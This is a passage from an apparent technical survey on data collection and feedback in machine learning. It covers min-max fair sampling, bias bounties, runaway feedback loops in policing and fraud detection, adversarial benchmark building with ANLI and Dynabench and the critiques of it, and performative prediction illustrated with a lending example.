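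If the team always labels a comment from the worse dialect, it labels only B until B has 400 labels and its error matches A's. After that, it divides the labels to keep the two errors roughly equal. But B's error can never fall below 20%, and A's reaches 19.9% with its 45th label. From then on, every label goes to B, however large the budget. After 10,000 labels, three possible rules compare as follows:

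| Rule | Labels in A | Labels in B | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worse dialect | 40 | 9,960 | 20.8% | 21.0% |
| Even split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| Half from the worse dialect, half at random | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7.0% | 21.2% |

Compared with an even split, always choosing the dialect with the higher error lowers B's error by 0.4 percentage points and raises A's by 14.4. This happens because only the highest group error counts, so even a tiny gain for B outweighs any loss for A that leaves A's error no higher than B's. A variant that reweights existing data was similarly extreme on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Within a few hundred steps, it had put all the weight on one of four racial groups, African Americans.

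Abernethy and colleagues recognised the problem and proposed the rule in the table's last row. For each draw, the team samples from the whole population with probability p, and otherwise from the worst-off group. In the example, p = 0.5 recovers nearly all of A's improvement and raises B's error by only 0.2 points. The team, rather than the algorithm, must choose p by judging how much the worst-off group should count.

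Random draws also protect against early mistakes. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2021) reports experiments in which rules that always chose the group that looked worst could settle on a poor mixture, much as uncertainty sampling can settle on a poor cut-off. The paper's method explores more and beat both uniform sampling and uncurated data. But its theory assumes that some mixture of groups equalises their errors. In the dialect example no such mixture exists in the long run, because any fixed share of a growing budget eventually brings A's error close to 5%.

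A team could instead compare how fast the errors are falling. Chen and colleagues use learning curves to estimate what additional labels would achieve. In the example, the curves would support an even split, because both dialects improve at the same rate for a given number of labels. The weakness is again that the floor is hard to estimate from small samples. If B's comments really depend on missing context, storing that context could lower the 20% itself.

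### Bias bounties

Another remedy is to require proof that a group's error can be reduced. Some companies pay outsiders to find security flaws in their software, and a bias bounty applies the same idea to bias in models. Twitter ran one in 2021 for its image-cropping algorithm, with written entries and human judges. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a bounty whose entries software can evaluate.

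A participant submits a rule g that picks out a group and a model h that does better on that group than the current model f. Let μ be the group's share of all cases and Δ the reduction in the error on that group. The organiser checks the entry on data that the participants haven't seen and accepts it if μΔ exceeds a threshold of roughly ε. The new model uses h for members of the group and f for everyone else, so the overall error falls by μΔ.

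In the dialect example, always labelling the worse dialect resulted in a classifier whose error on B could fall by at most 1 percentage point, even with a perfect entry. B accounts for half the comments, so μΔ for that entry is at most 0.005, and the organiser would reject it if ε were 0.01. A good entry for A could reduce the error on A by almost 16 points, giving a μΔ of nearly 0.08. The bounty would thus reward work on the dialect where the classifier can still improve, although its error there is currently slightly lower.

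Because every accepted entry lowers the overall error by at least ε, the process must end. Starting from an overall error of 20.9%, the organiser could accept at most 20 entries. An entry for one group might harm an overlapping group that an earlier entry had helped, so the full method checks for this and restores the better model where necessary. The guarantee requires a large checking set, and halving ε makes the required size about eight times larger.

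Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams reduced the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7% in 15 updates. The first two updates, for men and for women, together covered everyone in the data and accounted for 11.0 of the 11.3 points. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing a weak starting model for everybody. The other 13 updates, for groups such as real estate agents and retired people, reduced the error by another 0.3 points in total. The trial also lacked the full method's safeguards against overfitting to the checking data. Even so, teams that combined their own ideas with automated search did better than teams that relied on automation alone.

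The method can find errors only among the kinds of people already in the data. If the site's sample contains few typical speakers of B, a model may do well on the sample and badly on the real users. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that if a group's error stays high despite many participants' efforts, the organiser should collect better data on that group. The organiser may need to measure more variables rather than sample more people, but neither will help if the outcome is inherently unpredictable.

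### Loops that run the other way

Without intervention, many systems end up with less data, or worse data, on the people they serve badly, which is the opposite of fairness-driven sampling.

One reason is that dissatisfied people leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled the number of users λ in a group as

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ · ν(Rₜ) + b

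where R is the group's error, ν(R) is the share of users who stay, and b is the number of newcomers per round. If users leave in proportion to the error, so that ν(R) = 1 − R, a group with a constant error settles at b/R users. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group with a 10% error settles at 10,000 users and one with a 20% error at 5,000. A developer who retrains on this traffic then has twice as much data from the better-served group, so the next model suits that group even better.

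Even groups that start out equal can become unequal. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with the same number of users and similar, low error rates. By chance, one group came to have slightly fewer users, and retraining magnified the difference. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from that group. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) derives conditions under which such gaps in representation keep growing.

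Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a worst-case training method that does not require knowing anyone's group. It ignores examples with a loss below some threshold and gives extra weight to those far above it. They tested it on text autocompletion with tweets in African American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers retyped tweets with the help of one of ten systems, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. For African American English, the method raised the share who said they would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85 and the median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, with slight declines for Standard American English. The researchers simulated user numbers from these survey answers, and the workers copied assigned tweets rather than writing their own. The method also gives extra weight to mislabelled examples because they too have a high loss,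 a weakness it shares with adversarial benchmarks.

In predictive policing, the data reflect where the police went. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the only officer goes. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that area's colour is added to the urn.

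If the chance of discovering a crime on a visit is 10% in the first area and 11% in the second, and the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each, the second area will add about 1.1 balls for every one from the first. Its share of the urn rises, so the officer visits it more often and adds still more of its balls. At any mixture, the ratio of second-area to first-area balls among the new balls is 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn, so the process settles only when practically every visit goes to the second area. If the two areas have exactly the same crime rate, the final split is random, with odds that depend on the initial historical records.

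Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the visits, but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers propose discarding records in proportion to police presence. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. If p is the first area's share of patrols, the software then adds records from the two areas at rates of p(1 − p) × 10% and p(1 − p) × 11%, which have the correct ratio. This is the same idea as the 1/p weights in active learning. In simulations the corrected urn approached the true split, but this result depends on the assumption that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign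 and colleagues doubt.

Min-max sampling and the policing software both go wherever a number is highest. For min-max sampling, that number is an error rate on a separate comparison set, which new data tend to lower. The policing software instead uses a count of records, so another visit can raise the number but never lower it.

Fraud detection corrupts the labels instead. A bank that blocks an application for a new account never learns whether it was fraudulent, and banks commonly reuse blocked applications as examples of fraud. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) examined the consequences using more than 500,000 applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. They set their models to block 5% of honest applicants. At those rates, 10,000 applications would include 100 frauds, and the model would block 495 honest people. If the bank labels every blocked application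 as fraud and later finds the frauds it missed, about five in six of its "fraud" examples will be honest people.

Pombal and colleagues simulated four rounds of training. On the bank's own corrupted labels, the share of honest applicants blocked appeared to stay at 5%. On the true labels, it rose from 8% to 30% for older applicants, and the gap between age groups widened. Setting a separate threshold for each age group to equalize false-alarm rates on the bank's labels did not stop the true rates from drifting apart. Similarly, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, finds that enforcing a fairness criterion at one moment often fails to secure fairness later and can amplify discrimination. Lenders who retrain only on the loans they granted have a related problem, but their labels are missing rather than invented.

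### Privacy, consent and burden

A team that samples by group has to know who belongs to which group, which can be harmless for age bands but dangerous for sexuality. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes criticism of bias bounties from the standpoint of queer people, including the risks of being outed and of exposure to harmful content. The critics also say that companies running bounties on their own products have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the results. They want the affected community to own the bounty, and they want outside incentives for companies to respond. Community ownership would give people more say over what they disclose, but it would still expose them to harmful content, since somebody has to read abusive posts to label them.

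The method of Hashimoto and colleagues partly addresses privacy concerns because it never uses group membership. But the examples with the highest loss may not come from the group a developer hopes to protect, so its inventors consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. As for consent, people paid to write or label posts can decline the work, but users may never know that a team has sampled their comments from live traffic.

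Chen and colleagues think the benefits of collecting better data often outweigh the expense. They argue that the alternative, making predictions less accurate for some patients to match the error for others, is hard to justify in a hospital. This argument works only if the people who supply the data gain something from it. In the dialect example, raising B's labels from 5,000 to 9,960 lowers its error by 0.4 points, so its speakers would do nearly twice the work for almost no gain.

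It might even harm them if the labels are biased. Abernethy and colleagues warn that min-max training can reproduce prejudice in its labels, for example when arrests are used as a measure of crime. Sap and colleagues' study of dialect and offensiveness labels suggests that the dialect team faces the same danger. If the annotators don't know the dialect, more labels will mostly teach the classifier their misunderstandings, so the team should first find annotators who speak it.

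## Adversarial NLI and the tests of adversarial data collection, 2019 to 2022

A team that samples by group has to decide in advance which groups to check. In adversarial data collection, paid writers can instead try anything that might make the current model fail. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build a dataset for natural language inference.

A system for this task receives a context and a hypothesis and assigns one of three labels. If the context is "The museum closes at five on Sundays," the hypothesis "The museum is closed at six on Sundays" is an entailment, because the context makes it true. "The museum is open until midnight every day" is a contradiction. "The museum charges for entry" is neutral, because the context doesn't establish whether it is true.

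By 2019, the best models correctly labelled more than 90% of the test examples in SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and about 90% in MNLI, a more varied one. Part of this success came from shortcuts. People who write contradictions may use more negative words, for example, so a model can often find the label without the context. When Nie and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone, it still labelled 71% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. They reasoned that any such shortcut could also be used to fool the model, so writers would find it and their examples would help correct it.

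### One example, from writer to dataset

In the second round, a worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, received a Wikipedia passage about melee weapons. It explained that these are for fighting at close quarters, whereas ranged weapons work at a distance. The example then went through these steps:

1. The worker received a target label, contradiction, and had to write a hypothesis that was "definitely incorrect" given the passage.
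2. The worker wrote: "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
3. The model labelled this an entailment, so the attempt succeeded. After a correct answer, the worker would have tried again, up to ten times in all (five in the first round), with the model's probability for each label as feedback.
4. The worker explained the mistake: these weapons are no good at range.
5. Two other people checked the label. One chose contradiction and the other neutral, so a third person broke the tie by choosing contradiction.
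6. The example entered the round's development set, which researchers use to compare models before the final test.

Only verified errors like this one could enter the development and test sets of Adversarial NLI (ANLI). The training set contains the remaining verified errors and the hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, which nobody verified. Based on the reported error rates, roughly 85% of the training examples are failed attempts to fool the model and about 6% are verified errors. Models trained on ANLI therefore learn mostly from what people write when they try to fool a model, whether or not they succeed.

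Some of the test examples came from writers who wrote none of the training examples. One of the best models scored 49.7% on these and 53.7% on the whole test, so it gained little from learning particular writers' habits.

### Three rounds against stronger models

The first model in the loop was BERT, a language model from Google. For the next two rounds, the researchers used RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type. They trained several copies from different random starts and picked one at random each turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. After each round, they added the new examples to the training data and trained the next target model.

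| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa copies | RoBERTa copies, retrained |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development and test examples | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Verified errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Test score of the model in the loop | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| Later test score, BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
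| Later test score, RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Later test score, XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

The last three rows are for models trained on all three rounds and on older datasets. XLNet has a different design and never served as a target. The first target scores zero because the test contains only examples it got wrong. The later targets score above zero because an example that fooled one copy didn't always fool another.

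Verification removed many doubtful labels. Over the three rounds, the model's label differed from the writer's on 18.5% of examples, but other people confirmed the writer's label in only about half of those cases (9.5% of all examples). The rest might have been label noise, meaning labels that are wrong or that competent annotators would dispute. In the development sets, an expert flagged only 3% to 4% of examples as ambiguous or debatable.

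The rate of verified errors more than halved after the first round. Better models explain much of this, but the limit on attempts also rose from five to ten. Writers therefore kept trying longer on passages where they were failing, and each failed attempt lowered the rate. The third round added news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides, which made the model's task harder. On that round's Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell again, to 6.9%.

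The writers also changed their methods. Numbers or dates were involved in 38% of the first round's development examples but fewer than 20% of the third's. Wordplay and other tricky inferences became somewhat more common, as did examples that depended on the meanings of words. Some of this change probably came from the new kinds of text, but it is also consistent with writers dropping tricks that a model has learned to handle.

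The later tests were so hard that they were a poor measure of how well models used the context. RoBERTa scored 48.9% and 44.4% on rounds 2 and 3, and a version trained and tested on hypotheses alone scored 46.3% and 42.8%. To check whether poor training data might be the cause, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on ANLI. It reached about 86% on MNLI, as good as BERT trained on nearly six times as much data from SNLI and MNLI. They concluded that the data were sound and the tests very difficult.

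The new data also seemed useful for training. In one comparison, the researchers replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with the same number of ANLI examples. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45% to 73% on the first round's development set and from 27% to 42% on the third round's, while its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI hardly changed. But the large gains were all on examples collected in the same way as the new training data. The main dispute about the method became whether these gains would extend to other kinds of tests.

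### Dynabench and the case for a moving benchmark

Nie and colleagues had suggested that the rounds could continue indefinitely, with a new one whenever models caught up. In 2020, Facebook AI Research released Dynabench, a website for this. Visitors could try to fool a current model and see its answer immediately. Other people then checked the examples that fooled it. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) called the site a dynamic benchmark, one whose data people renew in rounds to challenge the latest models.

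They argued that fixed tests quickly stopped being useful. Models reached the top of GLUE, a popular set of language tasks, within a year, although its creators had thought it beyond the methods of the time. The same models still failed on simple examples outside the test. If people keep writing new examples to fool the best current model, a model can keep a high score only if it has few weaknesses left. The rate at which people fool the model becomes a measure of progress, and each error they find can be used to train the next model. The founders also thought average performance was less interesting than worst-case performance, because critical systems have to cope with the worst case.

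The site opened with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. The hate speech task used the rounds that Vidgen and colleagues had organised. Kiela and colleagues reported verified error rates of 33% to 44% and took them as evidence that language processing was far from solved. Their rate for natural language inference was 33%, but the rate reported for ANLI, which supplied nearly all of that task's examples, was 9.5%, so the two papers probably calculated the rate differently.

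The founders answered several objections in advance:

- **Unnatural data.** They agreed that people trying to fool a model write unusual text, and recommended mixing it with ordinary text for both training and testing.
- **Going in circles.** Writers might concentrate on one weakness while new models forget what earlier rounds taught. The founders advised testing on every round, and on good fixed tests too, rather than only on the latest data.
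- **Scores that can't be compared.** Machine translation contests already used new test sets in different years, and researchers accepted that their scores weren't comparable.
- **Cost.** An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. The founders hoped that the tests would last long enough to justify the price.

Later additions to the platform dealt with some of the practical problems. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) described a system that runs submitted models itself instead of relying on scores reported by their makers, so it can also measure the models' speed and memory use. *Dynatask* (2022) provided tools for setting up new tasks.

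### A randomized test in question answering

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial examples make better training data by randomly assigning writers to different methods. One group tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA, a similar model, and a third wrote questions without a model. In total, 741 people wrote questions.

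All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. They wrote five questions per passage and marked each answer in the text. Everyone received $0.75 per passage, and those writing against a model received another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, which could double their pay. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

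Kaushik and colleagues then matched the training sets passage by passage. If three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into one set. Three random questions from the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT, went into a second set, and three random questions from the writers without a model went into a third. Each set had about 11,300 training questions. They trained several models on each set, ten times per model, and tested them on earlier adversarial questions and on 12 outside datasets.

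These are some of the results for RoBERTa, given as the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly:

| Training questions | Adversarial test | Biomedicine | News | Wikipedia | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 60.0 | 34.1 |
| Random, written against BERT | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 65.4 | 38.1 |
| Written without a model | 12.8 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 24.4 |

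Training on questions that had fooled BERT helped on the adversarial test but hurt on the biomedical, news and Wikipedia questions. DROP, which includes many arithmetic questions, is an exception among the outside datasets, but its creators had also collected it adversarially. The disadvantage was larger when the model being trained was also BERT. In that case, questions written without a model gave significantly better results on nine of the 12 outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them.

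The middle row suggests that much of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Models trained on a random sample of the same writers' questions did almost as well on the adversarial test and recovered much of the loss on other tests. This supports the decision to keep failed attempts in ANLI's training set. Adding the new questions to 23,100 ordinary ones also narrowed many of the gaps, as Kiela and colleagues would have expected.

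The questions help to explain the results. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, "when" began 148 of the questions written without a model, 103 of a random sample of those written against BERT, and only 50 of those that fooled it. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers asked for them less often, and selecting the questions that fooled it reduced the share of date questions further. A model trained on the selected questions gets little practice with an ordinary kind of question. If every question has one correct answer, this change is a covariate shift in the training data.

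### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues had collected data in a single round, using fixed models. But the argument for a dynamic benchmark depends on repeated rounds, since each retrained model should lead writers to produce new kinds of examples. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) therefore ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, taken from old books on subjects such as yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Writers produced hypotheses that either followed from the passage or did not. The researchers ran three versions side by side:

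- In the first version, writers worked without a model.
- In the second, writers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- In the third, the researchers retrained the model after every round on everything that its writers had produced.

The researchers collected 550 hypotheses per round for each version, and a round took about a day. Three other people labelled each hypothesis, and two more did so if the first three disagreed. The researchers kept a hypothesis only if all three, or four of the five, agreed. That left about 7,000 examples per version. Writers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate, but they fooled the updated model less often as the rounds went on.

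For the test, eight specialists wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten passages without trying to fool any model. The researchers then removed 21 that other people found unclear. Training on examples written without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then the benefit levelled off. By the end, the model trained on data written to fool the updated model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on data written without a model, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. Training on data written to fool the fixed model gave an accuracy between these two.

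The adversarial hypotheses were also more varied. Those written against the updated model averaged 12 words, compared with 10 for those written without a model, and contained more distinct word pairs. They also had fewer shortcuts. A model given only the hypotheses got 70% of the labels right, compared with 75% on the data written without a model.

The advantage carried over to ALBERT, another language model, which had taken no part in the collection. ALBERT reached 85.8% with data collected using the updated model, 84.6% with data collected using the fixed model and 83.1% with data written without a model. By contrast, Lowell and colleagues found that examples chosen by active learning did not reliably help successor models. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial examples were still better value in the long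 run, because additional ordinary examples had almost stopped helping.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The number of rounds accounts for part of the difference. Kaushik and colleagues stopped after one round, and in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, ordinary data still gave better results at that point. A small set of difficult examples may leave gaps that later rounds fill, once the model handles the first tricks and writers have to find new ones.

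The test data probably matter more. Wallace and colleagues tested on the same ten passages they had trained on, with about 700 examples per passage. Kaushik and colleagues had at most five questions per passage and tested on other subjects and other styles of question. After twenty rounds, Wallace and colleagues' three final models had learned more about the ten passages, but on two outside datasets they all did about equally well, and no better than the starting model.

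The adversarial data did not visibly harm performance in that outside test, unlike in the question-answering study. One likely reason is that the models had already trained on SNLI, MNLI and another large dataset, so 7,000 unusual examples could not change much of what they had learned.

The experiments are therefore compatible. Adversarial data can be worth collecting when a team gathers many rounds from the material the model will later face, but a single round is a poor substitute for ordinary data when the model will be used elsewhere. An experiment with many rounds, many passages and tests on other sources would fill the gap between these findings by showing whether long-running collection produces broader ability, as originally hoped. A later section covers mathematical proofs about how much repeated rounds can achieve.

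### Does the test penalise the model that built it?

The dispute over tests is separate, because a hard test can still rank models incorrectly. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) objected that a model can score well on an adversarial test because its errors differ from those of the model the test was written to fool, even if it makes no fewer of them.

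Suppose a team has 1,000 ordinary examples and builds a test from the 100 that model A gets wrong. Model B gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong, but its errors are unrelated to A's, so it fails on only 20 of the 100 test examples. Model C gets only 80 of the 1,000 wrong, but its training is similar to A's, and it fails on 60 of the test examples.

| Model | Errors in all 1,000 | Errors in the test of 100 | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on the test |
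|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 200 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| C | 80 | 60 | 92% | 40% |

The worst model comes first. In general, the score of a model B on a test built from A's errors is

1 − P(B is wrong | A is wrong)

so it depends on how far the two models' errors overlap. B's other 180 errors count for nothing, because no example in the test would reveal them. Bowman and Dahl add that the selection can remove whole areas of language that the target already handles well. A new model could be bad at all of them without losing a point.

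ANLI's own scores show signs of this. With the same training data, RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6.2 points in round 1, where BERT was the target. In rounds 2 and 3, where RoBERTa was the target, it trailed XLNet by 1.8 and 3.9 points. The 1.8-point gap could easily be chance on a test of 1,000 examples, and the 3.9-point gap is borderline. Still, RoBERTa was slightly ahead of XLNet on SNLI and MNLI, so the reversal fits the objection.

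*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied the problem on a larger scale by filtering existing datasets instead of paying writers. The filtering program trains many simple classifiers on the target model's internal representations of random subsets of the data, then removes the examples that these classifiers usually get right, repeating the process until few easy examples remain. The study used 18 models as targets on four datasets and tested all 18 on each filtered version.

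Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI development data, but after filtering with the strongest target, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models also changed with the target. A model typically fell several places, and never rose, on a test filtered with that model as the target. Part of this instability is noise, since a few examples can change the ranking when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%.

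Stronger targets also left more examples on which the original annotators disagreed. Some of these may be difficult and others ambiguous or mislabelled. This finding applies less directly to ANLI, where people verified every test example after the model failed on it.

Phang and colleagues had much less evidence about data that people wrote adversarially. They trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. In rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at about chance, apart from the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa. RoBERTa scored clearly below chance. This suggests that a model does worse still on data written to fool it, but only two of their models had been targets for such data, and the researchers drew no strong conclusion.

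Kiela and colleagues had acknowledged the risk. Their remedy was to put several different models in the loop, and the fourth round of natural language inference on Dynabench used two model designs at once. They also noted that ANLI's results did not differ dramatically between models, which suggests that the models shared many of their weaknesses. They conceded that no set of current models can guarantee a fair test for future ones.

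This reply works well for the claim that adversarial tests are hard for models in general, but less well for rankings. Using several target models spreads the penalty across them, but a new model with unusual errors still avoids it. Making each new leading model the next target exposes its errors too, but only in the following round. ANLI scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another when either model, or a close relative of either, was used to build the test.

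Bowman and Dahl would rather improve fixed tests, with broader coverage, more reliable labels and more examples. Collecting enough examples becomes expensive as models improve. By their estimate, a few thousand are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%, but a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They also see a place for contests in which people look for each system's own errors and compare how hard the systems are to fool. This is close to Dynabench's idea of using the fooling rate as a score, and it requires writers of equal skill and passages of equal difficulty for every system.

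### What became of ANLI and Dynabench

In 2020, GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, barely beat guessing on ANLI when given only a few solved examples. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six openly available models from the Llama and Mistral families on round 3 in *Lost in Inference* (2024). The larger models far outperformed a BERT model trained for the task, but none of the six scored above 70%, while the best scores on some other inference datasets reached 80% to 90%.

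Those figures are out of date. They come from base models, which lack the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) describes the baseline scores on ANLI as high. Developers of leading models had also largely stopped using such tests. Madaan and colleagues found that, among the papers announcing large language models, only GPT-3's had reported a score on any natural language inference benchmark.

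Researchers still use ANLI for smaller models and for experiments with new methods. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses round 2 as one of its tests. *VAULT* (2025) automates the collection. One language model writes the adversarial hypotheses, and three others check the labels. This makes new rounds cheaper, but the labels then depend on models that may share some of the weaknesses the examples are supposed to expose.

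Dynabench moved from Facebook to MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that also tests computing hardware. By then it had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples. The consortium planned to use it for a wider range of benchmarks, including contests on dataset quality.

Facebook promised "steadily evolving benchmarks that won't saturate" when it announced its new scoring system in *Dynaboard* (2021). But researchers have mostly used the three original rounds of ANLI as fixed tests, because they need scores they can compare with earlier work. Newer benchmarks, covered in a later section, still select questions that current models fail.

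## Performative prediction and outcomes that change in tabular data

When a team picks posts to label or pays people to write them, the current model influences which posts enter the dataset, but not whether a given post is abusive. In lending, a model can also change the outcome it predicts. A bank that rates an applicant as risky charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Such data are usually tabular, with a row for each person and columns for the outcome and for features such as income and debts.

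In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome of publishing the forecast ŷ, with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal at a point where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

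### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning. In the paper, θ denotes a model's parameters, and a function D, called the distribution map, gives the distribution of cases D(θ) that results from deploying the model. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a case z, which consists of a person's features and outcome. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases its own deployment brings about:

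PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice, because the model makes the predictions and also affects the cases. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A performatively optimal model has the lowest PR(θ) of all the available models.
- A performatively stable model θₛ has the lowest average loss on cases from D(θₛ). Retraining on those cases would return the same model.

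A developer can check for stability by deploying a model, collecting new data and retraining. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that optimality is harder to check because the developer would have to know how every other model would perform if it were deployed.

### A lender that keeps retraining

Suppose all of a lender's applicants have identical records, so the model is a single number θ, the predicted chance of default. The lender sets the interest rate according to θ, and the true default rate is then 0.2 + 0.4θ. If θ is 0, everyone gets the lowest rate and 20% default. Each increase of 10 percentage points in θ raises the default rate by 4 percentage points.

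The lender's old data come from a time when every loan was cheap, so the first model predicts a default rate of 20%. The lender raises its interest rate to match, and 28% of borrowers default. The retrained model predicts 28%, and 31.2% default. The next model predicts 31.2%, and with further retraining both the prediction and the default rate approach 1/3, where they are equal.

To find the optimal prediction, let y be 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and let the loss be (y − θ)². If p is the default rate, the expected loss is

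p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = p(1 − p) + (p − θ)²

With p = 0.2 + 0.4θ, this simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2θ², which is lowest when θ is 0.

| Prediction θ | Default rate p | p(1 − p) | (p − θ)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28.0% | 0.202 | 0.006 | 0.208 |
| 0.28 | 31.2% | 0.215 | 0.001 | 0.216 |
| 0.312 | 32.5% | 0.219 | 0.000 | 0.219 |
| 1/3 (stable) | 33.3% | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 0 (optimal) | 20.0% | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

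The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and (p − θ)² measures how far the prediction is from the true rate. Retraining treats p as fixed and reduces only the second term. A prediction of 0 is 20 points too low, but it keeps loans cheap, which makes outcomes predictable enough to more than offset the error. In this example, every round of retraining increases the loss after deployment.

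Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the current data better, from steering, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. The lender cannot tell from its data at the stable point that steering would help. A third of the borrowers in that data defaulted, so predicting 0 would give a loss of 0.333 on their records, compared with 0.222 for the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore liken stable points to echo chambers.

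### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the data don't react too strongly. The theorem uses three constants:

- **ε** limits how strongly the data react to the model. If two models' parameters differ by δ, the distributions they bring about differ by at most εδ. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
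- **β** is the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β when a case, or θ itself, moves by one unit.
- **γ** is the strong convexity of the loss. The slope rises by at least γ for each unit increase in θ, so the loss curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl.

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model θₛ, and after k rounds of retraining

‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ · ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

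The argument compares two models whose parameters differ by δ:

1. The data they bring about differ by at most εδ.
2. The average slope of the loss, at any given θ, therefore differs by at most βεδ between the two datasets.
3. Retraining finds the point where the average slope is zero. Because the slope rises by at least γ per unit, a change of βεδ in the slope moves that point by at most βεδ/γ.

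Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

For the lender, ε is 0.4. The slope of the squared loss is 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2, and the factor is 0.4. The distance from 1/3 shrinks at this rate, from 0.133 to 0.053 to 0.021.

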